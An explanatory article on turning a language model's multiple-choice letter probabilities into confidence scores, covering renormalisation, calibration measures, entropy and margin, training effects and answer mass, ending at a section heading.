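# Reading confidence from a language model's letter choices: near-uniform and decisive answer probabilities

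## How a choice of letter becomes a set of probabilities

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Chat assistants use these probabilities to write. Developers also use language models as classifiers by giving the model a question with a few lettered options and having it answer with one letter. A help desk can sort its tickets this way, and researchers use the same method to score models on multiple-choice exams. The model computes a probability for every letter on the list, but the software usually keeps only the most probable letter, so the output doesn't show whether that letter was much more probable than the others or only slightly more.

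### From a support ticket to four probabilities

Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026), an explainer about a commercial classifier, includes an example support ticket. A customer's third payout of the week has bounced with an error message, and the customer has to pay two contractors by Friday. Four teams could handle the ticket: billing, technical, account and sales. A developer can ask an ordinary language model to choose by pasting the ticket into a prompt, asking which team should take it, listing the teams as (A) to (D), and ending with the word "Answer:". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used this layout in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), partly because each option then corresponds to a single token.

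A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, depending on how the model's tokenizer splits text. In Llama 2, an open model from Meta, "positive" is one token but "Positive" is two (Giovannotti and Gammerman, 2024, *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering*). Options with several tokens are awkward to compare because each option's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and because the same answer can have many wordings ("Washington", "George Washington") that split the probability between them. Labelling each option with a single letter avoids both problems.

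The model processes the prompt and produces one number for every token in its vocabulary, which holds tens of thousands of them. These numbers are the logits. The spot right after "Answer:", where the next token will serve as the answer, is the answer position. A function called softmax turns the logits there into probabilities:

$$P(k)=\frac{e^{u_k}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{u_i}}$$

Here $u_k$ is the logit of token $k$ and $K$ is the size of the vocabulary. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, only the differences between them matter, and the ratio of two tokens' probabilities grows exponentially with the difference. A token whose logit is about 4.6 higher than another's is 97 times as probable.

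Suppose softmax gives A a probability of 0.776 for the payout ticket, and gives B, C and D 0.008 each. These add up to 0.80, and the other 0.20 is on tokens that are not options, such as "The" or a line break. The letter readout leaves out those tokens and divides each of the four remaining probabilities by their total, a step called renormalisation, which gives 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. Applying softmax to the four letters' logits alone gives the same result, because the sum in the denominator of the full softmax cancels.

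The renormalised probability of A is therefore conditional on the next token being one of the four letters. The four probabilities add up to 1 even when none of the teams fits the ticket, so Jevals advises callers of that commercial classifier to add an "other" option.

### The same letter from a near tie

Now suppose another customer writes only "Still not working, please help." The same steps might go like this:

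| Token | Payout ticket, whole vocabulary | Payout ticket, A–D only | Vague ticket, whole vocabulary | Vague ticket, A–D only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (billing) | 0.776 | 0.97 | 0.216 | 0.27 |
| B (technical) | 0.008 | 0.01 | 0.200 | 0.25 |
| C (account) | 0.008 | 0.01 | 0.192 | 0.24 |
| D (sales) | 0.008 | 0.01 | 0.192 | 0.24 |
| All other tokens | 0.200 | – | 0.200 | – |

The option with the highest probability, the argmax choice, is A for both tickets. Greedy decoding, the simplest way to generate text, always outputs the most probable token, so it prints "A" both times. Even if the leftover 0.20 were all on one token, that token would still be less probable than A, at 0.216. The vague ticket goes to billing because billing's probability is 0.02 higher than technical's, but the output doesn't show how small that difference is.

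Most interfaces to language models have a temperature setting, a number by which the software divides every logit before softmax. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution, and values above 1 flatten it. As the temperature approaches zero, all the probability moves to the top token, so a call "at temperature zero" is greedy decoding. A developer who repeats the vague ticket ten times at that setting should get ten As, which would show that the procedure is repeatable but would not reveal the 0.27 probability.

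Sampling at temperature 1 would reveal the difference, because the software then draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Over a hundred draws limited to the four letters, the payout ticket would produce about 97 As and the vague one about 27. But repeated sampling is an inefficient way to estimate probabilities that the model has already computed in a single pass, so reading them directly is simpler where the interface exposes them.

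Temperature can also change a letter's probability without changing which letter is most probable, because dividing all logits by the same positive number preserves their order. At temperature 2, A's renormalised probability for the payout ticket drops from 0.97 to 0.77, but A is still the argmax choice. *Thermometer* (Shen, Das and colleagues, 2024) bases a correction method on this property, adjusting a model's probabilities without changing its accuracy. High accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that the probabilities are reliable.

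### Models that write and models that only choose

Research on letter probabilities often refers to base models and instruction-tuned models. A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers make an instruction-tuned model, such as a familiar chat assistant, by training a base model further to follow requests, often using human ratings of its replies. Shen and colleagues cite growing evidence that this extra training makes models more usable but often makes their probabilities a worse guide to whether the answer is right.

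Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, define a typed decision model by its interface. The caller sends a text or data record with questions and a list of options for each, and the model returns a probability for every option without writing any text. The commercial example is Jev, which TypeSafe released in early access on 15 September 2026. Laya is an open counterpart with 421 million parameters, published three days later by a single developer in India, according to Maier (2026) in *Laya, Jev and the Return of the Discriminative Model*. TypeSafe has not disclosed how Jev works, and Laya scores a marker placed at each option instead of a letter. But the letter readout can provide much the same service. *ThinkJev* (2026) describes open methods that get option probabilities from any open model by reading the logits of the option letters. In the 28 early papers that Tang and Zheng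 reviewed, the typed readout had not shown an accuracy advantage of its own over comparable readouts of label probabilities.

Jev put 0.97 on billing for the payout ticket, but some of its answers are nearly tied. Jevals also recorded a request about a coding agent that wanted to force its changes onto a repository's main branch. Given the options run, ask and block, Jev returned 0.50 for ask and 0.49 for block. A program that reads only the most probable option handles both replies the same way.

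### Calibration and how to measure it

Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, the launch post by TypeSafe's founder, promises "calibrated probabilities" with every answer. The term has an exact meaning. A classifier is calibrated if, among all the answers it gives with top probability $p$, a fraction $p$ are right:

$$\Pr(\text{answer is right}\mid\text{top probability}=p)=p\quad\text{for every }p$$

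If the probabilities are calibrated, about 75 of 100 answers given a probability of 0.75 should be right, though chance alone will typically shift the count by about four. Softmax turns any list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1, even if the numbers are uninformative, so it doesn't guarantee calibration. Giovannotti and Gammerman warn against reading its output as a calibrated probability for this reason.

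The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It requires labelled examples, that is, questions with known right answers. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

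with $n_b$ answers in bin $b$ and $n$ in total. Here is a small case with twenty tickets:

| Top probability | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 5 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 to 0.80 | 5 | 0.70 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 to 1.00 | 10 | 0.95 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.15 = 0.125, so confidence differs from accuracy by 12.5 percentage points on average.

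That figure depends on where the bins start and stop. Merging the two lower bins gives one bin of ten answers with an average confidence of 0.50, of which five are right. Underconfidence in one bin cancels overconfidence in the other, so the gap between confidence and accuracy disappears and the ECE falls to 0.075, although the answers haven't changed. Published studies also bin answers differently. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers, Giovannotti and Gammerman use ten of equal width, and Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, uses fifteen of equal width. Brom also notes that bins with few answers push the estimate upwards. Small differences in ECE between two papers may therefore mean very little.

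The Brier score, which needs no bins, takes the squared difference between each option's probability and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the rest), adds these up for each question, and averages the totals over questions. Lower scores are better. If billing is right, the distribution with 0.97 on A scores 0.001 and the near tie scores 0.71. If technical is right, the confident distribution scores 1.92, close to the maximum of 2, and the near tie scores 0.75. Some researchers use a shorter version with one probability and one squared difference per answer, in which always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. Forecasters can't expect to improve their Brier score by misreporting their probabilities. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21 on the shorter version, while an exaggerated forecast of 0.9 has an expected score of 0.25.

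AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and random confidence would give 0.5. In the twenty-ticket example, AUROC is 0.69 if every answer is assigned its bin's average confidence. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so squeezing them all into the range from 0.98 to 0.99 would leave it unchanged if their order stayed the same.

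### Calibrated but useless, miscalibrated but useful

Since ECE looks only at the values and AUROC only at the order, a classifier can do well on one and badly on the other. Two toy classifiers from ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* make the point. Both label images and both are right half the time. The flat classifier reports a confidence of 0.5 for every image. The overconfident one reports 0.9 for half of the images, where it is right 80% of the time, and 0.7 for the other half, where it is right 20% of the time. Working out the measures, with the short version of the Brier score, gives:

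| Classifier | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: 0.5 for every image | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Overconfident: 0.9 or 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.29 |

The flat classifier is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide which images a person should check. The overconfident classifier is badly calibrated, yet accepting only its answers with confidence above 0.8 keeps the more accurate half and raises accuracy from 50% to 80%. The flat classifier still gets the better Brier score, which combines calibration with how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

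The catch is in choosing the threshold. The overconfident classifier's average confidence is 0.8, so a team that wanted 80% accuracy and took the numbers at face value would accept every image and get 50%. To find the right cut-off the team needs labelled images. With labels in hand it could also replace 0.9 by 0.8 and 0.7 by 0.2, which brings the ECE to 0 and the Brier score to 0.16. The AUROC stays at 0.80, because the order has not moved. (A confidence of 0.2 could not be a top probability among four letters, which is never below 0.25; the toy confidence is a separate estimate of whether the label is right.)

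### A property of groups

Even perfect calibration only describes many answers taken together. Suppose a classifier answers a hundred tickets with a top probability of 0.70. Fifty are plain payout complaints, and it routes all of them correctly. The other fifty mix two languages, and it routes twenty of them correctly. It is right on seventy of the hundred, so calibration at 0.70 is perfect, even though its accuracy is 100% on the payout complaints and 40% on the mixed-language tickets. According to Brom, a reply of "billing, 0.97" supports a claim about the group of decisions made with that confidence, but none about the individual decision. Someone who knows nothing else about the ticket may still reasonably bet at those odds, provided the classifier is calibrated on tickets like it.

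That condition matters because the group depends on who is using the classifier. Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, imagines two companies that define spam identically but receive different mail. The same email with the same prompt gets the same probability at both. Suppose an email that mentions cheap pills gets 0.7. At a law firm, 70% of such emails might well be spam, but at an online pharmacy the figure might be 30%, since real customers write about pills too. One number cannot be right for both, so Molas concludes that users should treat Jev's outputs as scores and recalibrate them on their own labelled examples. The argument assumes that both companies send the same prompt. A pharmacy can say in its prompt that it is a pharmacy, which may lower the probability, but it would still need its own labelled emails to check whether the drop is the right size.

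## The arithmetic of near-uniform and decisive distributions

The payout ticket had probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and the vague ticket had 0.27, 0.25, 0.24 and 0.24. A person can see at a glance that only the first was a clear case. Software that handles thousands of tickets has to reduce each list to one number and compare it with a threshold. At least five methods can produce that number, and they sometimes rank the same two answers in opposite orders.

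### Five measures of a lead

Let the top probability, $p_1$, be the highest of the $k$ renormalised probabilities, and let $p_2$ be the second highest. The margin is $p_1-p_2$, and the log-odds margin is $\ln p_1-\ln p_2=\ln(p_1/p_2)$.

Entropy takes in every option:

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i\ln p_i$$

An option with probability 0 adds nothing to the sum. The entropy is 0 if one option has all the probability, and at its maximum, $\ln k$, if all $k$ options are equally likely. Dividing by $\ln k$ gives the normalised entropy, which runs from 0 to 1. Normalised entropy is high for near-uniform distributions, unlike the other four measures, which are high for decisive ones.

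Chance-corrected confidence measures how far the top probability has risen from $1/k$, its lowest possible value, towards 1:

$$c=\frac{k\,p_1-1}{k-1}$$

For the two tickets the measures come out as follows:

| Measure | Vague ticket | Payout ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| Margin | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Log-odds margin | 0.08 | 4.57 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.999 | 0.12 |
| Chance-corrected confidence | 0.03 | 0.96 |

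Entropy is easier to picture as $e^H$, the number of equally likely options that would have the same entropy. That number is 3.99 for the vague ticket and 1.18 for the payout ticket. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a language model predicts text, can be read in a similar way. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) explains that a model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens.

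The payout ticket's margin and chance-corrected confidence are both 0.96 because the two measures are equal when the losing options split the remaining probability equally, and differ otherwise. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* that (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) both have a chance-corrected confidence of 0.4, but their margins are 0.3 and 0.4 respectively.

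The difference is larger for the coding agent's request, where Jev gave 0.50 to ask, 0.49 to block and about 0.01 to run. The chance-corrected confidence is 0.25 and the normalised entropy is 0.68. The distribution is well away from uniform because run has almost no probability, but the margin between ask and block is only 0.01. The margin is therefore the more useful measure for a developer looking for answers that a small change in the prompt could flip.

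### The number of options

A top probability of 0.30 is barely above chance with four options and a substantial lead with twenty. If the other options share the remaining 0.70 equally, the figures are:

| Measure, top probability 0.30 | 4 options | 20 options |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each other option | 0.233 | 0.037 |
| Log-odds margin | 0.25 | 2.10 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.995 | 0.89 |
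| Chance-corrected confidence | 0.07 | 0.26 |

With twenty options and a top probability of 0.30, the most probable option is about eight times as probable as each of the others. The normalised entropy is still 0.89, because the other nineteen options share the remaining 0.70. Chance-corrected confidence separates the two cases, but it depends only on the top probability, so it would also be 0.26 if the second most probable option had 0.29.

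This dependence matters when someone applies a threshold from one task to another. In *Reinforcement Inference*, Sun (2026) ran the open model DeepSeek-v3.2 on 12,032 exam questions with ten options each. The top probability averaged 0.554 when the model's first answer was right and 0.249 when it was wrong. An average of 0.249 would be impossible with four options, where the top probability is always at least 0.25, but with ten options it is about two and a half times the chance level. Sun flagged an answer as uncertain if its entropy was above 0.8, which is 35% of the maximum for ten options. For four options, 0.8 would be 58% of the maximum, and the equivalent threshold would be about 0.48.

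The list can contain any tokens, not only letters. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) score free-text answers by taking the 100 most probable tokens at the start of the answer and computing 1 minus their normalised entropy. An even split among four tokens, with no probability on the other 96, scores 0.70, but the same split scores 0 if the list contains only those four. A reader therefore needs to know how many options went into the formula to interpret a confidence of 0.70.

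### Measures that rank answers in opposite orders

For a fixed number of options, chance-corrected confidence is a linear function of the top probability, so the two always rank answers the same way. Brom states that a threshold of $\tau$ on the top probability accepts the same answers as a threshold of $(k\tau-1)/(k-1)$ on chance-corrected confidence. With four options, a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.73. With only two options, entropy also gives the same ranking, because one probability determines the other.

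With three or more options entropy can disagree. Compare an even split between two options with a moderate lead over three rivals:

| Measure | (0.50, 0.50, 0, 0) | (0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.40 |
| Chance-corrected confidence | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The moderate lead is the more certain answer when measured by top probability, but the even split is more certain when measured by entropy, because two of its four options have probability 0. Brom proves the general result with two distributions that have no tie for the top option: (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) has the higher top probability, but (0.59, 0.41, 0) has the lower entropy. Adding options with probability 0 extends the example to any longer list.

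Both rankings are valid. If the probabilities were correct, the top probability would be the chance that the argmax choice is right, which is the relevant number when a program is about to act on that choice. Entropy is more useful for judging how much is left to find out. If the probability is split evenly between billing and technical, one more question to the customer may settle which is right.

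The disagreement matters in practice because different products use "confidence" for different measures. Laya's confidence field holds 1 minus the normalised entropy, according to Brom, while Jev's holds the chance-corrected confidence. Suppose a program accepts answers with a confidence of at least 0.35. With Jev's formula, it accepts the moderate lead (0.40) and rejects the even split (0.33). With Laya's, it rejects the moderate lead (0.15) and accepts the even split (0.50). A developer who swapped one model for the other and kept the threshold would reverse both decisions, even if the two models returned identical probabilities.

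Sun sent a question back for a second attempt if the entropy was above 0.8 or the top probability was below 0.6. Each condition catches some answers that the other misses. Two options at 0.55 and 0.45 have an entropy of 0.69, so only the top probability triggers a second attempt. If one option has a probability of 0.65 and the rest is spread evenly over nine others, the entropy is 1.42, so only the entropy triggers it.

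### Why the margin flattens out near 1

The margin can't exceed 1, so it differs little between strong leads. With two options at 0.99 and 0.01, the margin is 0.98. At 0.999 and 0.001 it is 0.998, and at 0.9999 and 0.0001 it is 0.9998. Over these three cases, the odds rise from 99:1 to 9,999:1, while the margin rises by less than 0.02. The log-odds margin rises from 4.6 to 6.9 to 9.2.

The log-odds margin has no upper limit, because under softmax it is simply the difference between the two options' logits, $u_1-u_2$. It is also the same before and after renormalisation. For two options, the margin follows from the log-odds margin $m$ by

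$$p_1-p_2=\frac{e^m-1}{e^m+1}$$

For small $m$ this is close to $m/2$. For large $m$ it flattens out just below 1.

*AnyJev Technical Report* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a use for differences in the flat region. The AnyJev software puts the same question to an open model several times with the options in rotated positions and averages the log probabilities. To save computation, it stops early once the lead is large enough. The researchers looked for thresholds at which the early answer would differ from the answer after all rotations on at most 1% of inputs. With the log-odds margin, they found such a threshold for all four combinations of model and task they tried, and with the ordinary margin, for two. When they chose the threshold on some inputs and checked it on others, the log-odds margin met the target in two of the four. Its advantage is real but rests on very few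 cases, and it concerns agreement with the model's own later answer, not accuracy.

Rounding can also make the log-odds margin useless. Jev returns probabilities to two decimals, and in Brom's data about three quarters of its answers have 1.00 on one option and 0.00 on the others. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so the margin is infinite for all of those answers.

### What next-token training rewards

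All five measures take the probabilities as given. Whether 0.97 is worth believing depends on what training pushed the model to do.

A base model learns from a penalty at each position in its training text. The penalty is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. This is the log loss. Like the Brier score, it rewards honest forecasts, a property that makes both of them proper scoring rules. Suppose that after a certain kind of prompt the training text continues with A 70% of the time and with B 30% of the time. A model that gives A a probability of $q$ and B the rest has an average loss of

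$$-0.7\ln q-0.3\ln(1-q)$$

The expected loss is 0.69 at $q=0.5$, 0.61 at $q=0.7$ and 0.76 at $q=0.9$. Setting the derivative to zero gives a single minimum, at $q=0.7$. Exaggerating confidence by raising $q$ above 0.7 increases the expected loss, because the loss on the 30% of cases that continue with B grows steeply as $1-q$ shrinks and outweighs the reduction on the other 70%.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give another argument that this training should produce roughly calibrated base models. They consider multiplying the probability of every answer above some threshold by a factor $s$, then renormalising. At $s=1$, the slope of the loss equals the total probability the model gives these answers minus their share of the training text. If the model gives them 0.9 in total and their share is 0.8, the slope is 0.1, and a slightly smaller $s$ would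 lower the loss. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment can't have such a gap once its training has reached a minimum. This is a weak form of calibration, since it concerns one threshold, and a model that has learned nothing and assigns uniform probabilities would also satisfy it.

Log loss rewards honest probabilities for the next token, which can differ from the probability that a statement is true. Aboulalaâ notes that a model can be perfectly calibrated on tokens and still give a high probability to a false statement because people often write it. The probabilities also depend on what people leave out. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

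The two kinds of honesty coincide when the training text reliably records right answers. Exam questions in a training corpus are probably followed by the correct letter most of the time, so the probability a model gives a letter should be close to the probability that the letter is correct. A private help desk's tickets may not be as reliable. Even a model trained on a corpus without errors can produce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that hasn't learned someone's birthday can honestly spread its probability over many dates, but it still has to choose one when it writes, and that date will probably be wrong.

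### Training for the best answer

Instruction tuning often changes the training target to giving the best answer. Wagner and Abend explain the effect with a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Someone paid for each correct call should always say heads, which is right 60% of the time. Calling heads on a random 60% of tosses and tails on the rest would be right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model trained to give the best answer should therefore put all its probability on heads, even if it has learned that the chance of heads is 0.6.

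In practice the training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the base model, so the shift stops part of the way. With the standard form of that penalty, which Aboulalaâ sets out, the optimal new probabilities are

$$p_{\text{new}}(y)\propto p_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $r(y)$ is the expected reward for answer $y$ and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Give the coin caller a reward of 1 for a correct call, so that heads has an expected reward of 0.6 and tails 0.4. Let the base model start at 0.6 for heads, and let $\beta$ be 0.1. The log-odds margin then rises by 0.2/0.1 = 2, from 0.41 to 2.41, and the probability of heads goes from 0.60 to 0.92. The coin and the model's information about it haven't changed.

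Wagner and Abend conclude that researchers who report overconfidence in tuned models are often making a category error, because the models' token probabilities were never meant to match the chance of being right. They recommend having the model write out its probabilities instead, though they concede that these are often poorly calibrated too. Their argument gives a reason to expect a gap between token probabilities and accuracy, but it doesn't rule out using token probabilities, since anyone with labelled examples can measure the gap and check whether high values still go with right answers.

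Developers can also apply a proper scoring rule to the options themselves. Brom reports that Laya's code uses a reward built from several such rules, and TypeSafe says that it trained Jev for calibration by reinforcement learning. The probability being scored is then much closer to the one a caller wants, which is the probability that the option is right. But a proper rule only makes honest probabilities the best strategy on the training examples. It doesn't guarantee that the model has learned them, or that they still hold for a new company's tickets.

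### One shape, several causes

The vague ticket's probabilities may be nearly uniform because the model lacks the product information needed to choose a team. A model with that information, or a person, could choose instead. Or the ticket may be too vague for anyone to choose, in which case a question to the customer could help. It's also possible that all four teams could handle the problem, so any answer is acceptable and no action is needed.

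*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes with 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question had a single right answer, another accepted any of several answers, and the third left out information needed to answer it. Five models answered in free text, and 16 scoring methods estimated how uncertain they were. If $N$ answers are equally good, a model that has learned all of them may give each a probability of $1/N$, so it looks less certain as $N$ grows. The researchers measured how well each score picked out bad answers, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is ideal. The probability of the generated answer scored 0.58 on questions with one right answer and 0.42 on those with several. All 16 methods did worse on the questions with several right answers.

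Ambiguity had the opposite effect. When a question was incomplete, the models rarely requested clarification and usually answered one interpretation with apparent confidence. In the distributions that Goloburda and colleagues plotted for one model, these answers looked less uncertain than ordinary wrong answers. If letter choices behave the same way, some tickets as vague as "Still not working" will get a decisive distribution and pass a confidence threshold.

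Telling the causes of uncertainty apart requires more information than the original probabilities provide. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) describes a test that clarifies the question and measures the uncertainty again. Uncertainty fell most for questions where the method had attributed it to ambiguity and least where the method had attributed it to gaps in knowledge. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) likewise reports that a separate signal of ambiguity helps predict errors from uncertainty scores.

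A near tie can also hide a preference that a bias has cancelled. Zhang and colleagues use a simple model in which each option's logit is the sum of one part for its content and one for its position in the list. Suppose the content favours D by 1.5 over three equal rivals, which would give D a probability of 0.60. If the last position carries a penalty of 1.5, all four options end up at 0.25. If instead the content favours no option and the first position carries a bonus of 2, option A gets 0.71, whatever the ticket contains. Experiments that reorder the options can measure how large such biases are in real models.

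Wording can also create a near tie. Imperatrice and colleagues gave Jev a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble, describing the same consequences once as gains and once as losses. Jev chose the certain outcome in all 500 responses for gains and in 485 of 500 for losses, but its mean confidence was about 90% for gains and between 16% and 25% for losses.

Decisive distributions are just as hard to interpret. The payout ticket's 0.97 may come from real knowledge of what billing teams do, but a model can also be confident and wrong. Imperatrice and colleagues asked Jev whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and also belong to an activist group. The first option can't be less probable, since everyone who fits the second also fits the first. Jev got the well-known version of this problem right in all 500 responses and an adapted version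 wrong in all 500. On the adapted version, its mean confidence was 94% or 95%, depending on the order of the options. Gabriel and Wang warn that their entropy score likewise can't distinguish a known fact from a falsehood to which the model gives a high probability.

A distribution may also be decisive only because the logits were scaled up. Dividing the vague ticket's logits by 0.02 would raise billing from 0.27 to 0.97 without adding any information about the ticket. A temperature of 0.02 is extreme, but the coin example shows how training can have a similar, smaller effect. Someone who sees only the 0.97 can't tell how much of it comes from scaling, and the other measures don't help because all five are computed from the same probabilities.

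No universal cut-off separates guesses from informed choices. A top probability of 0.60 could come from a base model that is right 60% of the time at that level, or from a tuned model that is right far less often. A developer has to set the cut-off for a particular model, prompt, list of options and stream of inputs, and consider how much harm a wrong answer would do.

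## Experiments on where and how the letter is read

Suppose a model's next-token probabilities at the answer position are 0.004 for A, 0.001 for B, and 0.0005 each for C and D. The other 99.4% of the probability is on other tokens, perhaps because the model was about to begin a sentence with "The". Dividing the four letter probabilities by their total, 0.006, gives 0.67, 0.17, 0.08 and 0.08, which looks like a clear preference for A. These renormalised probabilities would be the same if the letters had 99.4% of the total in the same proportions, so all five measures of a lead have the same values in both cases.

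### Answer mass

The answer mass is the share of the full next-token probability that falls on the allowed labels before renormalising:

$$m=\sum_{j=1}^{k}P(\ell_j)$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the label of option $j$. An option's raw probability is its renormalised probability multiplied by $m$. For the payout ticket, $m$ is 0.80, so A's raw probability is 0.80 × 0.97, or 0.776. In the example above, $m$ is 0.006.

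Zhang and colleagues caught a fault this way while testing AnyJev on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. Chat models expect special markers around each message, and a chat template is the code that inserts them. In gpt-oss's format, a reply opens with a header, then a marker for the kind of text that follows. The template ended the prompt after the header, so the next token should have been that marker, not a letter. The answer mass was 0.000, but the answers still looked plausible. In the published benchmark runs, gpt-oss-20b has an answer mass of 0.999.

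The researchers now check answer mass before accuracy and exclude results with low answer mass. On a yes/no task of detecting malicious instructions in a text, they dropped three of eleven models, with answer masses of 0.976, 0.710 and 0.408.

A plausible-looking answer may contain no information. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a short note about a passage and a multiple-choice question on that passage. The models had to choose 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 as their forecast of how many of 100 people who read only the note would answer correctly. But the quoted question ended with its own instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and many models followed that instruction first. For the open model Qwen3-4B, a letter was the most probable token on 118 of 120 such prompts, and the median answer mass of the five numbers was about $10^{-15}$.

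Renormalising still produced a forecast every time. Guo and colleagues compared the forecasts with whether a reader model answered correctly across 240 passages. The AUROC averaged 0.49 for three Qwen3 models, which is no better than chance.

They then started the model's reply with an answer stem, "Out of 100 such readers, about", and read the next token. The stem raised the median answer mass from below one half to above one half on all nine models they tried, and the average AUROC for the three Qwen3 models rose to 0.62. The forecasts were still weak. The Brier score improved from 0.47 to 0.254, but always forecasting 0.5 would have scored 0.250.

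### Raw and renormalised confidence

Researchers compute the ECE of letter answers from either the raw or the renormalised probability of the chosen letter, and often give both versions the same name. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) measured how much this choice matters. It audited 15 open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and its main calibration results come from five instruction-tuned ones. The five benchmarks were film-review sentiment (SST-2), inference between sentences (MNLI), news topics (AG News), school science questions (ARC-Challenge) and harder exam questions with ten options (MMLU-Pro). Each question came in five prompt versions, so the five models gave 125 combinations of model, benchmark and prompt, with 500 examples in each.

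For every combination they computed the ECE twice from the same probabilities. The two figures differed by 0.149 on average, with a 95% interval from 0.118 to 0.184:

| Prompt version | Mean difference in ECE | Median | Largest | Combinations above 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 0.135 | 0.028 | 0.596 | 24% |
| Instruction first | 0.085 | 0.056 | 0.502 | 4% |
| Three worked examples | 0.247 | 0.204 | 0.655 | 52% |
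| Changed output format | 0.173 | 0.100 | 0.825 | 24% |
| No explicit instruction | 0.107 | 0.047 | 0.501 | 16% |
| All | 0.149 | 0.065 | 0.825 | 24% |

The median of 0.065 is well below the mean, so a minority of combinations with very large shifts accounts for much of the average. The largest shift came from Mistral-7B on film reviews with a changed output format, where the ECE was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with renormalised ones. Renormalising can only raise a confidence, so the raw values must have been far too low. The model was right about nine times in ten but gave its chosen label almost no probability as the next token, because the software was reading a position where the model was about to write something else. The renormalised ECE alone would hide this problem, and a reader who saw only the raw ECE would conclude that the model's confidence was useless.

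The interface returned only the 200 most probable tokens, which could distort the renormalised figures. All ten letters were among those tokens for 78.6% of the MMLU-Pro examples. The missing letters had so little probability that Karmakar and Chatterjee consider the effect minor, but an interface that returns only a handful of tokens could leave out much more of the letters' probability.

Besides stated confidence, the audit measured how much accuracy depended on the prompt. Across the four prompt versions other than the one with the changed format, Mistral-7B's best and worst accuracy on film reviews differed by 50 percentage points, while the gap for Phi-4-mini, about half its size, was 8 points. Across ten instruction-tuned models, size poorly predicted this variation on every benchmark.

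The right definition of confidence depends on how the answer will be used. If a program will force a choice from the list, the other tokens can't occur, so the renormalised probability is the right one to use. The raw probability is the right one for finding out whether a model would begin its reply with "A" when its output is unrestricted. Karmakar and Chatterjee prefer the renormalised form for comparing studies and ask researchers to state which one they used. It is better to report the answer mass as well as the renormalised probability, because multiplying the two gives the raw probability.

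Raw probabilities can also hide a useful signal. The software package lm-polygraph has a method called P(True), which shows a model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and takes the raw probability of "True" as the confidence. Guo and colleagues tested it with three Qwen3 models on 500 exam questions from the benchmark MMLU and 500 trivia questions from TriviaQA. Letters took up nearly all the probability, and "True" and "False" together had a median of at most $10^{-10}$ on MMLU. Three ways of reading the answer gave these average AUROCs:

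| Readout | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Raw probability of "True" | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| "True" renormalised against "False", same position | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Labels A and B, renormalised after an answer stem | 0.63 | 0.87 |

The raw score depends both on how likely the model is to write either of the two words at that point and on which one it favours. Here the first factor obscured the second, and renormalising removed the first factor. Renormalising had not helped the reader forecasts, so a tiny answer mass is a reason to test the scores against known answers, but doesn't by itself prove that they are worthless.

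### Spaces, spellings and pooled labels

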